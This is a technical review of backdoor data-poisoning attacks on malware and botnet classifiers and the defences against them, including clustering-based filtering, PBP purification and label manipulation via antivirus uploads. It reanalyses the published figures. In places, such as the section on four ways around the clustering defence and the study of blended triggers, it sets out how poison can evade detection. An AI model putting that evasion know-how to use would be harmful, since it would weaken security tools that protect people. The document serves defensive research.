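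A standard anomaly detector had done far worse against the same attack. In the 2023 paper, Severi and colleagues trained an isolation forest on a clean tenth of the training data and used it to look for poisoned rows at a 1% poisoning rate. Its F1 score never exceeded 0.019. At the same poisoning rate, the clustering defence left less than 1% of the poisoned rows in the training set, without using any clean data.

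The 6.45% ASR at a poisoning rate of 0.5% may come from one bad run. Every ASR in the table is a multiple of 0.05%, which is consistent with testing 200 triggered rows in each of ten runs, and the researchers used 200 rows in 2023. If they did the same here, 6.45% means 129 successes in 2,000 attempts. These could be spread over all ten runs, or they could all have come from a single run with an ASR of 64.5%.

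The amount of leftover poison fits the explanation of a single bad run better. On average, 2.72% of the 714 poisoned rows stayed in the data, or about 19 rows per run. That is probably too few to create a backdoor, since even 143 rows produced an ASR of only 51% without any defence. If all the leftovers were in one run, it would have kept about 194 poisoned rows, and an ASR of 64.5% would fall between the undefended results for 143 and 714 rows. This is a conjecture, because the published tables contain only averages. If it is right, the average reflects how often the cleaning fails, and the occasional failure leaves a working backdoor.

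Patching left an ASR of 9 to 11% at every rate from 0.5% upwards. This consistency suggests a systematic cause. Some of the trigger's eight features may survive the patching, so that the model still learns from them, though Severi and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

### What the defence costs on clean traffic

The defence tables omit the F1 and FPR of an undefended model. The 2023 attack paper by Severi and colleagues partly fills this gap with measurements of clean models. The tree model had an F1 of 95.9%, with a precision of 99.6% and a recall of 92.5%. The network had an F1 of 92.7%, with a precision of 97.1% and a recall of 88.7%.

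They did not report the FPR, but their other figures allow an estimate. With those precision and recall values, both models could reach their 99.9% accuracy only if roughly 0.6 to 1.1% of the test rows were malicious. At 0.8%, 100,000 rows would contain 800 malicious and 99,200 benign ones. The tree model would catch 740 of the malicious rows and raise about 3 false alarms, an FPR of 0.003%. The network would catch 710 and raise about 21, an FPR of 0.02%.

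An undefended tree model would thus raise about 30 false alarms per million benign rows, compared with 200 to 2,100 after filtering and up to 800 after patching. An office of 100 computers could generate about a million rows in an eight-hour day if each computer used ten destination ports in every 30-second window, so filtering could raise its daily false alarms from about 30 to as many as 2,100.

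This looks milder in the F1 scores. At a 5% poisoning rate, filtering gave an F1 slightly above the clean baseline, probably by chance. It lowered F1 by about one point or less at 0.5% and 1%, and by 9 to 10 points at 0.1% and 2%. The loss shows no trend with the amount of poison, so it seems to depend on which clean clusters happen to be left over when the defender stops.

The result at 0.1% poisoning is the most relevant for a vendor that has not been attacked. Only about 143 rows were poisoned, so nearly everything the defence discarded was clean, and F1 fell from about 96% to 86%. A vendor that cleaned its data this way before every retraining could see a similar drop each time, whether or not anyone had poisoned the data.

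### The neural network

For the network, the cost was far higher. The table gives the results after filtering, again with the full trigger.

| Poisoning rate | F1 | FPR | False alarms per million benign rows | Poisoned rows left in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 48.2% | 1.45% | 14,500 | 11.0% |
| 0.5% | 46.0% | 1.62% | 16,200 | 31.7% |
| 1% | 52.3% | 1.30% | 13,000 | 13.9% |
| 2% | 49.3% | 1.36% | 13,600 | 12.0% |
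| 5% | 64.6% | 0.83% | 8,300 | 20.5% |

False alarms alone can account for the drop in F1 to 48%. In the 100,000-row example, an FPR of 1.45% means about 1,440 false alarms. If the network still caught 710 of the 800 malicious rows, only a third of its alarms would be genuine and its F1 would be 48%, as in the table. The same calculation comes within about four points of the reported F1 at the other four rates. The network apparently still detected the botnet about as well as before, but flagged dozens of times as much harmless traffic.

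In the conference version, Severi and colleagues summarise the effect of filtering as an FPR of 0.02 to 0.21% and an F1 of 86 to 97%, but those ranges cover only the tree model under the full trigger. Their claim that the defence preserves the classifier's usefulness therefore holds for trees, with some exceptions, but not for this network.

The researchers do not explain why the network suffered so much more than the trees. Two explanations seem possible, both conjectures.

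The network may score clusters poorly. OPTICS groups the rows without using the classifier, so the trees and the network should start from much the same clusters. Yet less than 3% of the poisoned rows got through the defence with the trees, compared with 11 to 32% with the network, so the difference probably arises in the scoring step. If the network's losses rank the clusters badly, the defender will discard useful clean clusters and keep some poisoned ones, which would explain both problems in the table.

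Alternatively, the network may be more likely than a tree model trained on the same rows to misclassify benign traffic as malicious when that kind of traffic is missing from the training data. Training the network on data that the tree model had cleaned would help distinguish the two explanations. If the scoring is at fault, most of the false alarms should disappear.

The conference paper gives no ASR for the network after filtering, and a low ASR would be hard to interpret. A model that flags this much harmless traffic might also flag malware carrying the trigger because it now flags anything unfamiliar, even if it has partly learned the backdoor.

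### The generated trigger

Much more of the poison survived with the generated trigger than with the full one, although the clustering step should find both equally easily, since the generated trigger's rows also lie close together in the influential features. The table covers the tree model after filtering. The third column applies the reported percentages to the number of poisoned rows at each rate.

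| Poisoning rate | Poison left in the training data | Approximate rows left | F1 | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 31.0% | 44 | 93.3% | 0.07% |
| 0.5% | 49.6% | 354 | 88.5% | 0.18% |
| 1% | 48.6% | 695 | 93.2% | 0.08% |
| 2% | 38.5% | 1,100 | 89.1% | 0.17% |
| 5% | 65.4% | 4,675 | 90.1% | 0.14% |

The defence still did better than chance, since discarding a random fifth of the benign rows would leave about 80% of the poison. But with the full trigger, it had left at most 2.7% of the poison.

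Severi and colleagues attribute this to a stealthier trigger. A more specific guess is that the scoring step is again the cause. The defender clusters the rows on four features but computes the loss with a model that uses all 1,100 or so. A poisoned cluster may stand out on the four features and still get a low loss, because the rest of each row looks like ordinary benign traffic. The defender would then add it to the clean set early. Since the defence accepts or rejects whole clusters, an average of about 50% could also mean that almost all the poison got through in half of the runs and none in the others.

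The researchers argue in the conference paper that the poisoned rows left in the data are less serious than they look. In their view, the attacker designed this trigger for stealth rather than effectiveness, which limits its success even when some of those rows remain. The paper does not report an attack success rate to support this.

Earlier results from Severi and colleagues make the argument doubtful for tree models. In 2023, they found that the generated trigger exceeded an attack success rate of 80% against trees once at least 0.5% of the training rows carried it. After filtering at an original rate of 1%, about 695 poisoned rows remain, almost as many as in an undefended attack at 0.5%. At an original rate of 5%, more than six times as many remain. The backdoor could be weaker after filtering for other reasons, but the amount of remaining poison alone would not explain it.

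The argument is stronger for the neural network, where the generated trigger fools even a clean model. The researchers treat such evasion as outside the scope of their defence.

### Malware files

On the EMBER subset, the undefended attack succeeded between 25% and 99% of the time, depending on the setting. Severi and colleagues report that filtering reduced this to between 6% and 21%, a large improvement but short of the near-total removal they achieved on network traffic. Some of the remaining successes may be due to evasion rather than the backdoor.

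| | No defence | Filtering | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR at 2% poisoning | 59% | no more than 21% | 68% |
| False alarms per million benign files at 1% poisoning | about 11,200 | 20,800 | 16,400 |

Patching failed at a 2% poisoning rate, where the attack success rate (ASR) was 9 points higher than with no defence. With only two seeds, the increase could be noise, but there is no sign that patching helped. The detection step was probably not the problem. Filtering worked on the same kind of suspicious clusters, so most of the poison must have been in them.

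The patching itself is therefore probably at fault, and it may again have left part of the trigger in place. This is also conjecture, and it would explain why patching did so much better on traffic only if the defender overwrote a larger share of the trigger there.

The false positive rate without a defence comes from the 2020 attack paper, in which Severi and colleagues measured 1.12% for a clean LightGBM model. Poisoning changed it by less than 0.1 percentage points. That model was trained on all 600,000 labelled files, while the defended models were trained on a tenth of EMBER. Models trained on less data usually make more mistakes, so the defence may not have caused the whole increase in false positives.

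At face value, filtering adds 9,600 false alarms per million harmless files and patching adds 5,200. This would barely lower the F1 score. The 2020 model had an F1 of 98.6%, and if its FPR rose to 2.08% while it missed no more malware than before, its F1 would still be 98.1%. Half of the files in EMBER's test set are malicious, so false alarms have little effect on F1. In CTU-13, where more than 98% of the test rows are benign, an FPR of only 0.21% cut F1 to 86%.

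Even the undefended figure of 11,200 is too high for a product that scans customers' computers, so a vendor would raise the model's cut-off and catch less malware. The useful comparison would be how much malware each model catches at the same low FPR, such as 0.1%. If the defended models needed a much higher cut-off to reach that rate, the defence would reduce detections as well as add false alarms.

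### The rule based on changes in loss

The 2024 paper also tests the alternative to the fixed threshold, the rule that looks for unusual changes in loss. On CTU-13, this rule left the backdoor weaker but still useful to an attacker. For full triggers at poisoning rates of 0.5% and above, the ASR was 30 to 53%, compared with 80 to 88% without a defence.

On EMBER, the rule worked when the defender combined it with filtering. The difference between the datasets could come from the number of clusters, though no published work confirms this. The rule is less sensitive when there are few clusters, and OPTICS may find more in EMBER than in the traffic data because benign software is so varied.

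The fixed threshold is therefore the only stopping point that worked on both datasets, but a vendor using it will lose some clean data along with the poisoned data.

### Filtering or patching

According to Severi and colleagues, patching protects less than filtering but keeps the classifier more useful. Averaged over the five poisoning rates on CTU-13, the tree model raised about 980 false alarms per million benign rows after filtering and about 420 after patching. But at most of these rates, about one in ten malicious rows containing the trigger got past the patched model.

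Patching's average advantage depends on the two rates at which filtering did badly. At 0.5%, 1% and 5%, filtering gave a higher F1 and a lower ASR than patching, and its false alarms were within 200 per million of patching's. A defender at those rates would have had little reason to patch. Patching mainly helps when filtering discards an important group of clean rows, and a defender can partly check for that by inspecting the discarded clusters.

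Filtering is the safer choice for malware classifiers unless further tests show which features need overwriting. Patching avoided 4,400 false alarms per million at a 1% poisoning rate, but at 2% it may leave a working backdoor.

### Who has repeated the results

No group outside the original team appears to have published a replication, and Utomo and colleagues left this defence out of their 2026 tests. The EMBER and loss-change results appear only in the 2024 version, not in the paper published at the military communications conference.

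The original tests of the defence cover two datasets, CTU-13 and EMBER. In 2023, Severi and colleagues also backdoored classifiers for a newer set of botnet traffic, from 2018, and classifiers that distinguish video traffic from chat or file transfers, but the defence tests include neither. Both datasets are public and the researchers list a code repository, so another group could repeat the experiments and publish the result of each run alongside the averages.

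## 2025: repairing a trained malware classifier with a small clean set

The clustering defence requires the full training set and the ability to retrain the model. A bank that buys a finished malware classifier has neither. Its analysts may notice that the product keeps passing files related to known malware, but they cannot search the vendor's data for poisoned samples. Nguyen and Tran developed PBP (Post-training Backdoor Purification) for this situation and presented it at the NDSS security symposium in 2025. PBP repairs the network with a small set of clean samples, and the defender does not need to know the trigger or the poisoning rate.

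### What a backdoor does to batch normalisation

PBP relies on batch normalisation, a common type of neural-network layer that keeps each neuron's activations in a similar range during training. It replaces an activation a with

a′ = γ × (a − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ² are the average and variance of that neuron's activations over the current batch of samples, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the network learns γ and β. The layer also stores running averages of μ and σ², which the finished network uses when it judges files one at a time. A buyer therefore receives a rough statistical summary of the training data along with the model.

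If an attacker poisoned the training data, the summary covers two groups of samples. Suppose a share π of samples carry the trigger and the backdoor shifts a neuron's average activation by Δ. The neuron's activations are then a mixture of two distributions. If both have variance σ², the mixture's average moves by πΔ and its variance becomes

σ² + π(1 − π)Δ²

If 1% of the samples are poisoned and shifted by five standard deviations, the average moves by only 0.05 standard deviations, but the variance grows by 25%. The defender can look for this increase in variance without identifying the poisoned samples, a task at which activation clustering failed on CTU-13.

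Most evidence for the shift comes from images. *UNIT* (2024) compared how 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images activated the neurons responsible for a backdoor. The activations for the two groups overlapped in a clean network but were clearly separated in a backdoored one. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) reports a similar shift and shows mathematically, for a simplified network with one hidden layer, that closing the gap improves accuracy on triggered inputs. Nguyen and Tran also found the shift in an Android malware classifier. Malware with and without the trigger produced similar activations in a clean network but very different ones in the backdoored network.

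### Finding the backdoor neurons

The defender has the backdoored network and a small clean set, but no triggered samples with which to activate the backdoor. PBP's first phase therefore looks for the responsible neurons indirectly. The defender creates a new network with random weights and trains it on the clean set with the objective

L = L<sub>CE</sub> + α × L<sub>align</sub>

L<sub>CE</sub> is cross-entropy, the same log loss that the clustering defence uses to score clusters. The alignment term, whose weight is α, is

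L<sub>align</sub> = Σ<sub>l</sub> ( ‖μ<sub>l</sub> − μ̃<sub>l</sub>‖ + ‖σ²<sub>l</sub> − σ̃²<sub>l</sub>‖ )

The sum runs over the layers, μ<sub>l</sub> and σ²<sub>l</sub> are the activation statistics of the backdoored network, and the symbols with a tilde are those of the new network. Minimising both terms should produce a network that classifies malware and has internal statistics similar to those of the backdoored network.

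The defender uses this network only to find which neurons matter most for matching the statistics, then discards it because the clean set is too small to train a usable classifier. In each layer, PBP selects the 5% of neurons with the largest gradients, meaning those where a small change would affect the objective most, and treats them as likely backdoor neurons. The slides by Nguyen and Tran describe a related quantity, the trace of the Hessian, which measures how sharply the loss curves around the current weights.

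It is unclear which statistics the new network should match in this phase. The researchers say it should match those stored in the batch-normalisation layers, which were computed from both clean and poisoned samples. Their printed formula instead compares the two networks on the current batch, which contains only clean samples. The backdoored network's weights would still influence that comparison, but the statistics would not include the poisoned samples.

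### Pushing those neurons away from the backdoor

The second phase returns to the backdoored network. The defender adds random noise to its weights, so that it has to relearn part of its task, then fine-tunes it on the clean set with cross-entropy alone. Most updates are the ordinary kind,

θ ← θ − η × ∂L<sub>CE</sub>/∂θ

where θ stands for the weights and η for the step size. On every second pass, PBP adds an update in which the selected 5% move in the opposite direction:

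θ ← θ − η × m ⊙ ∂L<sub>CE</sub>/∂θ

The vector m is −1 for the selected neurons and 1 for all others, and ⊙ means that each weight's update is multiplied by the matching entry in m. The reversed step increases the loss along the selected weights, which should break up the backdoor. The ordinary steps then repair the damage to normal classification. Reversing the selected weights' updates at every step would reduce accuracy too much, because all the neurons are connected.

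Batch-normalisation layers normally update their stored averages during fine-tuning, so the clean samples should gradually replace the old mixture, although nothing in this phase directly forces the statistics back to clean values. The researchers also prove that the procedure converges if the steps are small enough, but the proof uses an approximation, assumes that every weight is reversed instead of 5%, and does not address whether the backdoor disappears.

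A defender has to choose α, the amount of noise, and the share of neurons to reverse. The researchers chose these values partly by measuring the attack success rate, which a defender cannot do without the trigger. Reversing only 0.1% of the neurons left the backdoor in place, and reversing 15% reduced the network's accuracy on clean samples.

### Results on Windows malware

The main tests used a network with three hidden layers and about 50 million weights. The researchers applied the combined strategy from the 2020 malware attack to EMBER at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 5%. They reserved 10% of the training data, about 60,000 files, as the clean set.

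They compared PBP with five ways of fine-tuning:

- Plain fine-tuning updates the whole network.
- Linear probing updates only the last layer.
- FT-init replaces the last layer with random weights and then trains everything.
- FE-tuning also replaces the last layer, but freezes it and trains the rest.
- Feature shift tuning (FST) pushes the weights of the last layer away from their original values.

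None of the five worked on EMBER, where the ASR was about 99% before fine-tuning and 99.2 to 99.9% afterwards. PBP lowered it to 15.4 to 17.8%. PBP's figures for 0.5% and 2% poisoning are identical to two decimal places in both ASR and accuracy, which may be a copying error.

A clean network classified 70% of the same triggered malware as benign, so poisoning accounted for only about 29 points of the 99% attack success rate (ASR). Removing the backdoor perfectly should have left an ASR of about 70%. PBP's ASR is more than 50 points lower, so PBP must also have made the network harder to fool with benign-looking features or more likely to flag files in general.

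The loss of accuracy suggests that more frequent flagging played a part. Accuracy on clean files fell from about 99% to 96.5%, which the researchers attribute to the repaired network flagging benign files as malware. They do not report the repaired network's FPR, but half of EMBER's test files are benign, and the backdoored network had an FPR of about 1%. If the repaired network still catches as much ordinary malware as before, its FPR must be nearly 6%.

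### Results on Android malware

The Android tests measure backdoor removal more cleanly because nearly all of the attack's success came from the poison. The researchers used Jigsaw Puzzle to protect Kuguo, the largest malware family in the dataset, and a clean network missed only 0.01% of the triggered samples. The table gives the ASR after each method when the clean set is 10% of the training data, or about 9,800 apps.

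| Poisoning rate | Before | Plain fine-tuning | Linear probing | FT-init | FE-tuning | FST | PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 82.9% | 81.5% | 98.7% | 82.4% | 70.4% | 81.1% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 98.6% | 97.1% | 98.8% | 13.3% |
| 2% | 99.5% | 100% | 98.9% | 56.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 56.1% | 1.9% | 0.9% |

PBP was the only method that worked at all four poisoning rates. The others failed at 0.5% and 1%, which need the fewest poisoned apps. But at 2%, FE-tuning and FST removed the backdoor more completely and kept accuracy at about 98.6%, compared with 96.6% for PBP. In their slides, Nguyen and Tran describe the other methods as leaving an ASR above 90%, which is true of only some of these results.

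PBP also worked on networks with 22 to 120 million weights, leaving an ASR of 4 to 15%, and on a convolutional network, leaving 2 to 5%. It did about as well as FST on CIFAR-10 photographs.

### How far the 1% claim holds

Nguyen and Tran say PBP reduces the ASR from 100% to almost 0%, a hundredfold improvement, with clean data equal to 1% of the training set. The closest result is from the Android test at 5% poisoning, where PBP reduced the ASR from 99% to 0.79% and all five other methods left it above 97%. On EMBER, they say the lowest ASR PBP can reach is around 15%. Their detailed results for smaller clean sets cover only Android.

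The next table shows those results as ranges over the four poisoning rates. The FPR is again an estimate, which assumes the repaired network catches as much ordinary malware as it did before the repair. Estimated the same way, the backdoored networks had an FPR of 0.5 to 0.7% and an accuracy of about 98.6%.

| Clean set | Apps in it | ASR after PBP | Accuracy on clean apps | Estimated FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
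| 1% | 983 | 0.7–4.0% | 91.3–95.7% | 4–9% |
| 2% | about 1,970 | 0.2–18.4% | 93.6–96.5% | 3–6% |
| 5% | about 4,900 | 8.2–14.9% | 96.3–96.5% | about 3% |
| 10% | about 9,800 | 0.9–13.3% | 96.6–96.9% | 2–3% |

The smallest clean set gave consistently low ASRs and the worst accuracy. About 92% of the test apps are benign, so a model that labeled every app benign would have about 92% accuracy. With 1% clean data and 0.5% poisoning, the repaired network's accuracy was 91.3%. The ASR is therefore low partly because the network flags far too many apps, and the headline claim leaves this out.

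More training recovers some of the lost accuracy. After another 20 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on the 10% clean set, accuracy rose to between 97.5 and 98.2%, which implies an FPR of 1 to 2%, and the ASR stayed between 0.03 and 8.3%. The researchers did not report the same experiment for the 1% set, where the damage was greatest.

### What the clean set has to contain

The clean set must also cover enough malware families. The Android training data contained 323 families. When the clean set included only three, the ASR was 100% and accuracy was 91.95%, which suggests that the network had started classifying almost everything as benign. With about 30 families, the ASR fell to 0.6%.

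The ratio of malware to benign samples in the clean set also mattered. On Android, one malicious app for every 100 benign ones left an ASR of 49%, while four for every 100 lowered it to 0.1%. On EMBER, one malicious file for every ten benign ones left an ASR of 35% and reduced accuracy to 83%.

These results agree with *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025), which tested leading purification methods with different kinds of clean data. The methods needed high-quality samples from the same distribution as the training data and were much less effective with samples from other sources. This is a problem for a buyer who has never seen the vendor's training data.

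The researchers did not test PBP with a fine-tuning set that they knew to be poisoned. They assume that the defender can make sure the data are clean, and they leave the effect of poison to future work. In the closest experiment, they replaced between 20 and 100% of the fine-tuning set with samples from the original training data. The attack success rate was 0.03% on Android and 13 to 17% on EMBER, no worse than with separate data. They do not say whether they removed the poisoned samples first. If they did not, and drew the samples at random, about 5% of the fine-tuning set would have carried the trigger at 100% replacement, and the result would suggest that PBP tolerates some poison.

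### Checking 6,000 files

For a dataset of EMBER's size, a 1% set is 6,000 files, and the 10% set used in the main tests is 60,000. Checking 6,000 files would take one analyst 1,000 hours, or more than half a working year, at an assumed ten minutes per file, and more than three working years at an hour per file. Severi and colleagues say security data is markedly more expensive to collect and validate than images or text, but neither they nor the PBP researchers give a figure.

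Against a clean-label attack, a defender would only have to check the benign half of these files, but an ordinary malware check would not find the poisoned ones. They really are harmless, so an analyst or a third-party labelling service would correctly call them benign. An analyst could only catch them by recognising a trigger that nobody has described. It is more practical to take benign files from sources that an attacker could not have influenced, such as installers obtained directly from software publishers, although such a collection would probably contain too little of the obscure software in the training data.

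The PBP paper argues that collecting a small clean set is feasible because public archives offer malware freely and defenders can create variants of existing samples. This helps with the malicious half of the set, but not with the benign half, where the poison would be.

### Who can use which defence

PBP suits a buyer who has a neural network's weights and can run training on them. The researchers' scripts for both datasets take about an hour on a single graphics card. The researchers mention classifiers offered as an online service, but a customer who can only send files and receive verdicts could not use PBP, because it needs the weights. It also needs batch-normalisation layers, so it does not apply to tree ensembles. A vendor that trains LightGBM on its own data would need the clustering defence, which requires the training data but no clean set.

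A vendor that trains neural networks on its own data could use either PBP or the clustering defence. With the clustering defence, the neural network had a false positive rate of 0.8 to 1.6% on botnet traffic. Nobody appears to have tested PBP on network traffic. Selective Amnesia, which like PBP repairs a network with clean data, left part of the backdoor in place on the botnet traffic even with a 10% clean set.

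The published ASRs do not show which defence is better, because the tests differed in almost every respect. On EMBER at 2% poisoning, the clustering defence with filtering left an ASR of at most 21%, and PBP left 17.8%. Severi and colleagues defended LightGBM models trained on a tenth of EMBER, where the attack succeeded 59% of the time without a defence. The PBP researchers defended a large network on the full dataset, where the attack succeeded 99% of the time without a defence and the trigger alone made a clean model misclassify 70% of the malware.

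The two groups also count successful attacks differently. Severi and colleagues exclude malware that a clean model would miss, while the PBP researchers count all triggered malware that the model classifies as benign. Excluding the missed malware changes the EMBER figures by only about one point if the clean model is tested on each file before the trigger is added, because a clean network misses about 1% of ordinary malware. If it is tested on files with the trigger, the exclusion would remove about 70% of the malware in the PBP test.

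## 2025 to 2026: attackers who adapt to the defences

Severi and colleagues tested the clustering defence against attacks that were older than the defence. An attacker who has read about the defence can adapt to it. In their 2025 conference paper, they consider four ways of doing this and argue that each should make the attack less successful or less stealthy, but they report no experiments on any of them.

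### Four ways around the clustering defence

An attacker could put the trigger in less important features. The defence clusters samples on only the few most important features, where the poisoned samples would have nothing in common, so they would not form a group. Severi and colleagues argue that the attacker would need a large set of less important features that they can manipulate, which is hard to find. A trigger in features that the model largely ignores would also probably work less often. In the 2024 version, Severi and colleagues describe a milder form that mixes relevant and irrelevant features, and concede that it would let the attacker accept less success in return for a lower risk of discovery.

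The 2023 traffic experiments support this reply, since triggers in randomly chosen features did worse on average. Jigsaw Puzzle gives reason to doubt it, because its trigger got 74 to 98% of the protected family's malware past a neural network without being restricted to the most important features. Nobody appears to have tested the clustering defence against this attack.

The attacker could also try to place some poison in the largest cluster, which the defence accepts as clean without computing its loss. The first model would then learn the trigger, its loss on the other poisoned clusters would fall, and those clusters would join the clean set early. Severi and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate where the training data are dense and to place poison there without weakening the attack. They add that existing stealthy attacks imitate benign data but do not target the densest regions,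 and that it is uncertain whether an attack that did so would succeed.

This answer depends on the dataset. According to the 2024 version, the largest cluster usually contains at least half of the training set. An attacker could easily find a cluster that size, but its many clean samples would also dilute the poison. The figure is very unlikely to hold for EMBER, where all the benign files make up only half of the training set.

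An attacker could spread the poison over many clusters by using several different triggers. Severi and colleagues object that each trigger would then appear in fewer samples, so the model would associate it less strongly with the benign class. Their clustering of CTU-13 supports this objection. One run produced about 700 clusters, of which the 80% rule discards about 140. To outnumber the discarded clusters, an attacker with 714 poisoned rows would have to divide them among more than 140 clusters, or about five rows each.

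Finally, the attacker could add high-loss noise. The noisy clusters would fill the discarded fifth and push the poisoned clusters into the accepted 80%. Severi and colleagues consider this easier than the other three, but it requires extensive changes to the training set, which makes the attack easier to notice. A vendor could watch for a sudden rise in the number of high-loss clusters between retrainings. The amount of noise needed depends on the minimum cluster size for OPTICS, which neither version of the paper gives.

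### Poison that blends in

Except for the objection to added noise, the replies all depend on the assumption that hiding the poison weakens the attack, and the 2024 paper has some evidence for this. On a tenth of EMBER at 1% poisoning with no defence, the combined strategy had an attack success rate of 9%, compared with 34% for the independent ones. At 4% poisoning, the rates were 49% and 99%. On network traffic, the generated trigger reached 30 to 62% against tree-based models, compared with 51 to 88% for the full trigger. In 2023, the generated trigger had exceeded 80%.

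The October 2026 study by Utomo and colleagues examines the same trade-off with stronger attacks. Besides ASR, it reports poison recall, the share of poisoned samples that a sanitisation method removes. The main method was isolation forest, applied to 32 features and set to treat 2% of samples as anomalies. The table gives averages over three runs at 1% poisoning. "Malware-like" poisoned samples are benign files that resemble malware.

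| Trigger values | Poisoned files | EMBER 2018: ASR | EMBER 2018: poison caught | EMBER2024: ASR | EMBER2024: poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Random | 78% | 100% | 16% | 100% |
| Rare | Malware-like | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Weak evidence | Random | 70% | 100% | 15% | 100% |
| Weak evidence | Malware-like | 99% | 99.7% | 99% | 100% |
| Occurring together in benign files | Random | 47% | 0.1% | 7% | 1.2% |
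| Occurring together in benign files | Malware-like | 87% | 0% | 72% | 2.6% |

The ASR columns are for models trained on data from which the vendor has removed no poison. Using rare values gave an ASR of up to 99%, but isolation forest found every one of those poisoned files. In the 2020 tests, removing all of them brought the ASR down to 1%. An attack with a high ASR in the table can therefore still fail against a vendor that runs a simple anomaly detector.

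When the values occurred together in real benign files, isolation forest found almost none of the poison. Discarding 2% of the data at random would catch about 2% of the poison. Isolation forest did about that well on EMBER2024 and worse on EMBER 2018. The poisoned files apparently looked more ordinary than the average file.

Blending in still weakens the attack, since the combined strategy has the lowest ASR in every comparison. But on EMBER 2018 the drop in ASR shrank from 31 points to 11 when the poison was in malware-like files, and the blended attack's ASR rose from 47% to 87%. A defender can no longer assume that poison that escapes the filter is too weak to matter. Utomo and colleagues count only triggered malware that a clean model detects, so ordinary evasion does not explain the 87%.

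The drop was less predictable on EMBER2024. The blended attack averaged 72% with malware-like files over three runs, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points, so one or two runs could have moved the average a long way.

The study also tested five new ways of choosing trigger values, and two of them kept most of the attack's strength while being hard to detect. With malware-like files, these two had an ASR of 79 to 99%. Isolation forest caught 1 to 29% of the poison and spectral signatures caught less than 10%. HDBSCAN did better, but still caught only 27 to 44%.

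Against the rare and weak-evidence values, HDBSCAN caught 64 to 77% of the poison and spectral signatures caught 59 to 98%. Spectral signatures did much better than in 2020, when they removed 15% of the benign files and caught about 16% of the poison. Utomo and colleagues standardised the features first, which may explain part of the difference.

These results are limited because the triggers exist only as feature values, not in working programs. The experiments also used only LightGBM and two datasets of Windows files, with a single poisoning rate in the analysis. The classifier was not retrained after cleaning, so the attack success rate that remains when a method removes a third of the poison is unknown. The clustering defence is cited but not tested.

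### What the clustering defence might do with such poison

The HDBSCAN result is the closest thing to a hint about how OPTICS would perform, because both methods look for dense groups. HDBSCAN caught more of the two hard-to-find variants than isolation forest, which looks for outliers. OPTICS may have the same advantage, but HDBSCAN used 32 features and no loss scores, so the comparison is loose.

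One conjecture is that the clustering defence's loss scores could help against poisoned files that resemble malware, because its first model should assign a high loss to benign files that resemble malware. If the poisoned files formed their own clusters, those clusters would probably end up in the discarded fifth, along with harmless programs that resemble malware.

The scores do not help if the poison shares clusters with genuine files, as it may when the trigger values occur together in real software. In the 2024 tests on EMBER, the fixed threshold let through a larger share of the poison from the combined strategy than from the independent ones. The rule based on changes in loss, combined with filtering, did better, reducing the attack success rate from 49% to 1.5% at 4% poisoning, with a false positive rate of 2.4%.

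That is the best published evidence that the clustering approach can handle blended malware triggers, but it comes from only two runs at each poisoning rate. At lower rates, the attack succeeded just 4 to 19% of the time even without a defence, so there was little to defend against. The tests also did not include malware-like files, with which Utomo and colleagues found the blended attack most effective.

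In the same experiments, with the rule based on changes in loss, patching raised the ASR from 4–19% without a defence to 20–36%, at poisoning rates of 0.5 to 2%. One possible reason is that when patching overwrites the most important features with random values, the model learns that benign files can contain almost any combination of them, and so would treat those features as weaker evidence of malware.

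General-purpose defences may not be a reliable fallback. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) reported that three representative general-purpose defences gave limited protection against a new clean-label attack on neural networks that read raw bytes. For network traffic, *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that pruning and fine-tuning a backdoored model greatly weakened the backdoor but did not guarantee its removal.

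### Attacks on the labels

The clustering defence treats every sample labelled malicious as clean. Antivirus engines assign the labels, and Severi and colleagues reasoned in 2020 that an attacker does not control those engines.

An attacker may be able to influence antivirus engines without controlling them. In *Trust Under Siege* (2025), Lan, Demetrio and colleagues altered harmless Android apps so that the engines would label them as malicious, without making the apps harmful. They uploaded 160 of these apps to VirusTotal, where an average of 13 out of 62 engines flagged each app and none went unflagged. As a control, they submitted 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and rebuilt without the alteration, and no engine flagged any of them. They later had VirusTotal delete the 160 apps.

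The team then simulated the effect of such labels on classifiers by relabelling 328 harmless apps as malicious in a training set of about 32,000. At an FPR of 0.1%, the share of malware that a neural network caught fell from 55% to 43%, while the share caught by gradient-boosted trees fell only from 85% to 84%. In a targeted version of the attack, five mislabelled variants of one popular app made the trees flag the genuine app in every run at an FPR of 1%, while their detection of malware stayed the same.

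These attacks make the classifier miss more malware in general or raise false alarms against a chosen program. They have no trigger, so they are not backdoors, but they break the assumption that only the benign class contains poisoned samples. The clustering defence would miss all the samples these attacks poison.

The defence could even make the false alarms worse. The first model would train on the mislabelled apps and learn to treat similar harmless apps as malware. The correctly labelled originals would then have a high loss, and the defence could discard them as suspicious, leaving only the mislabelled copies to train the final model. Nobody appears to have tested this.

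Lan and colleagues tried defending with Deep k-NN, which looks for samples whose label disagrees with those of their nearest neighbours, but it gave no consistent protection. The mislabelled variants lie close together, so each one's neighbours carry the same wrong label. Against the targeted attack with 100 variants, the trees still flagged the genuine app in every run at an FPR of 1%. The method also reduced detection when there was no attack. With 11 neighbours, the share of malware that clean trees caught at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 88% to 73%.

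Some researchers assume that the attacker can set labels directly. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) considers an attacker who publishes a poisoned copy of a public traffic dataset or bribes a data-labelling company. If this attacker labels malware with a trigger as benign, the clustering defence will at least search the right class. But if the attacker puts the trigger in samples labelled malicious, so that harmless traffic carrying it sets off alarms, the defence will not search that class.

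A vendor's exposure to mislabelled uploads depends partly on how many antivirus engines must flag a file before it is labelled malware. The original EMBER dataset required more than 40, so it would have left out an app with 13 detections entirely. EMBER2024 requires only five, according to Xin and colleagues, and would have included the app as malware. A stricter rule keeps out more of these uploads, but it also excludes new malware that only a few engines recognise.
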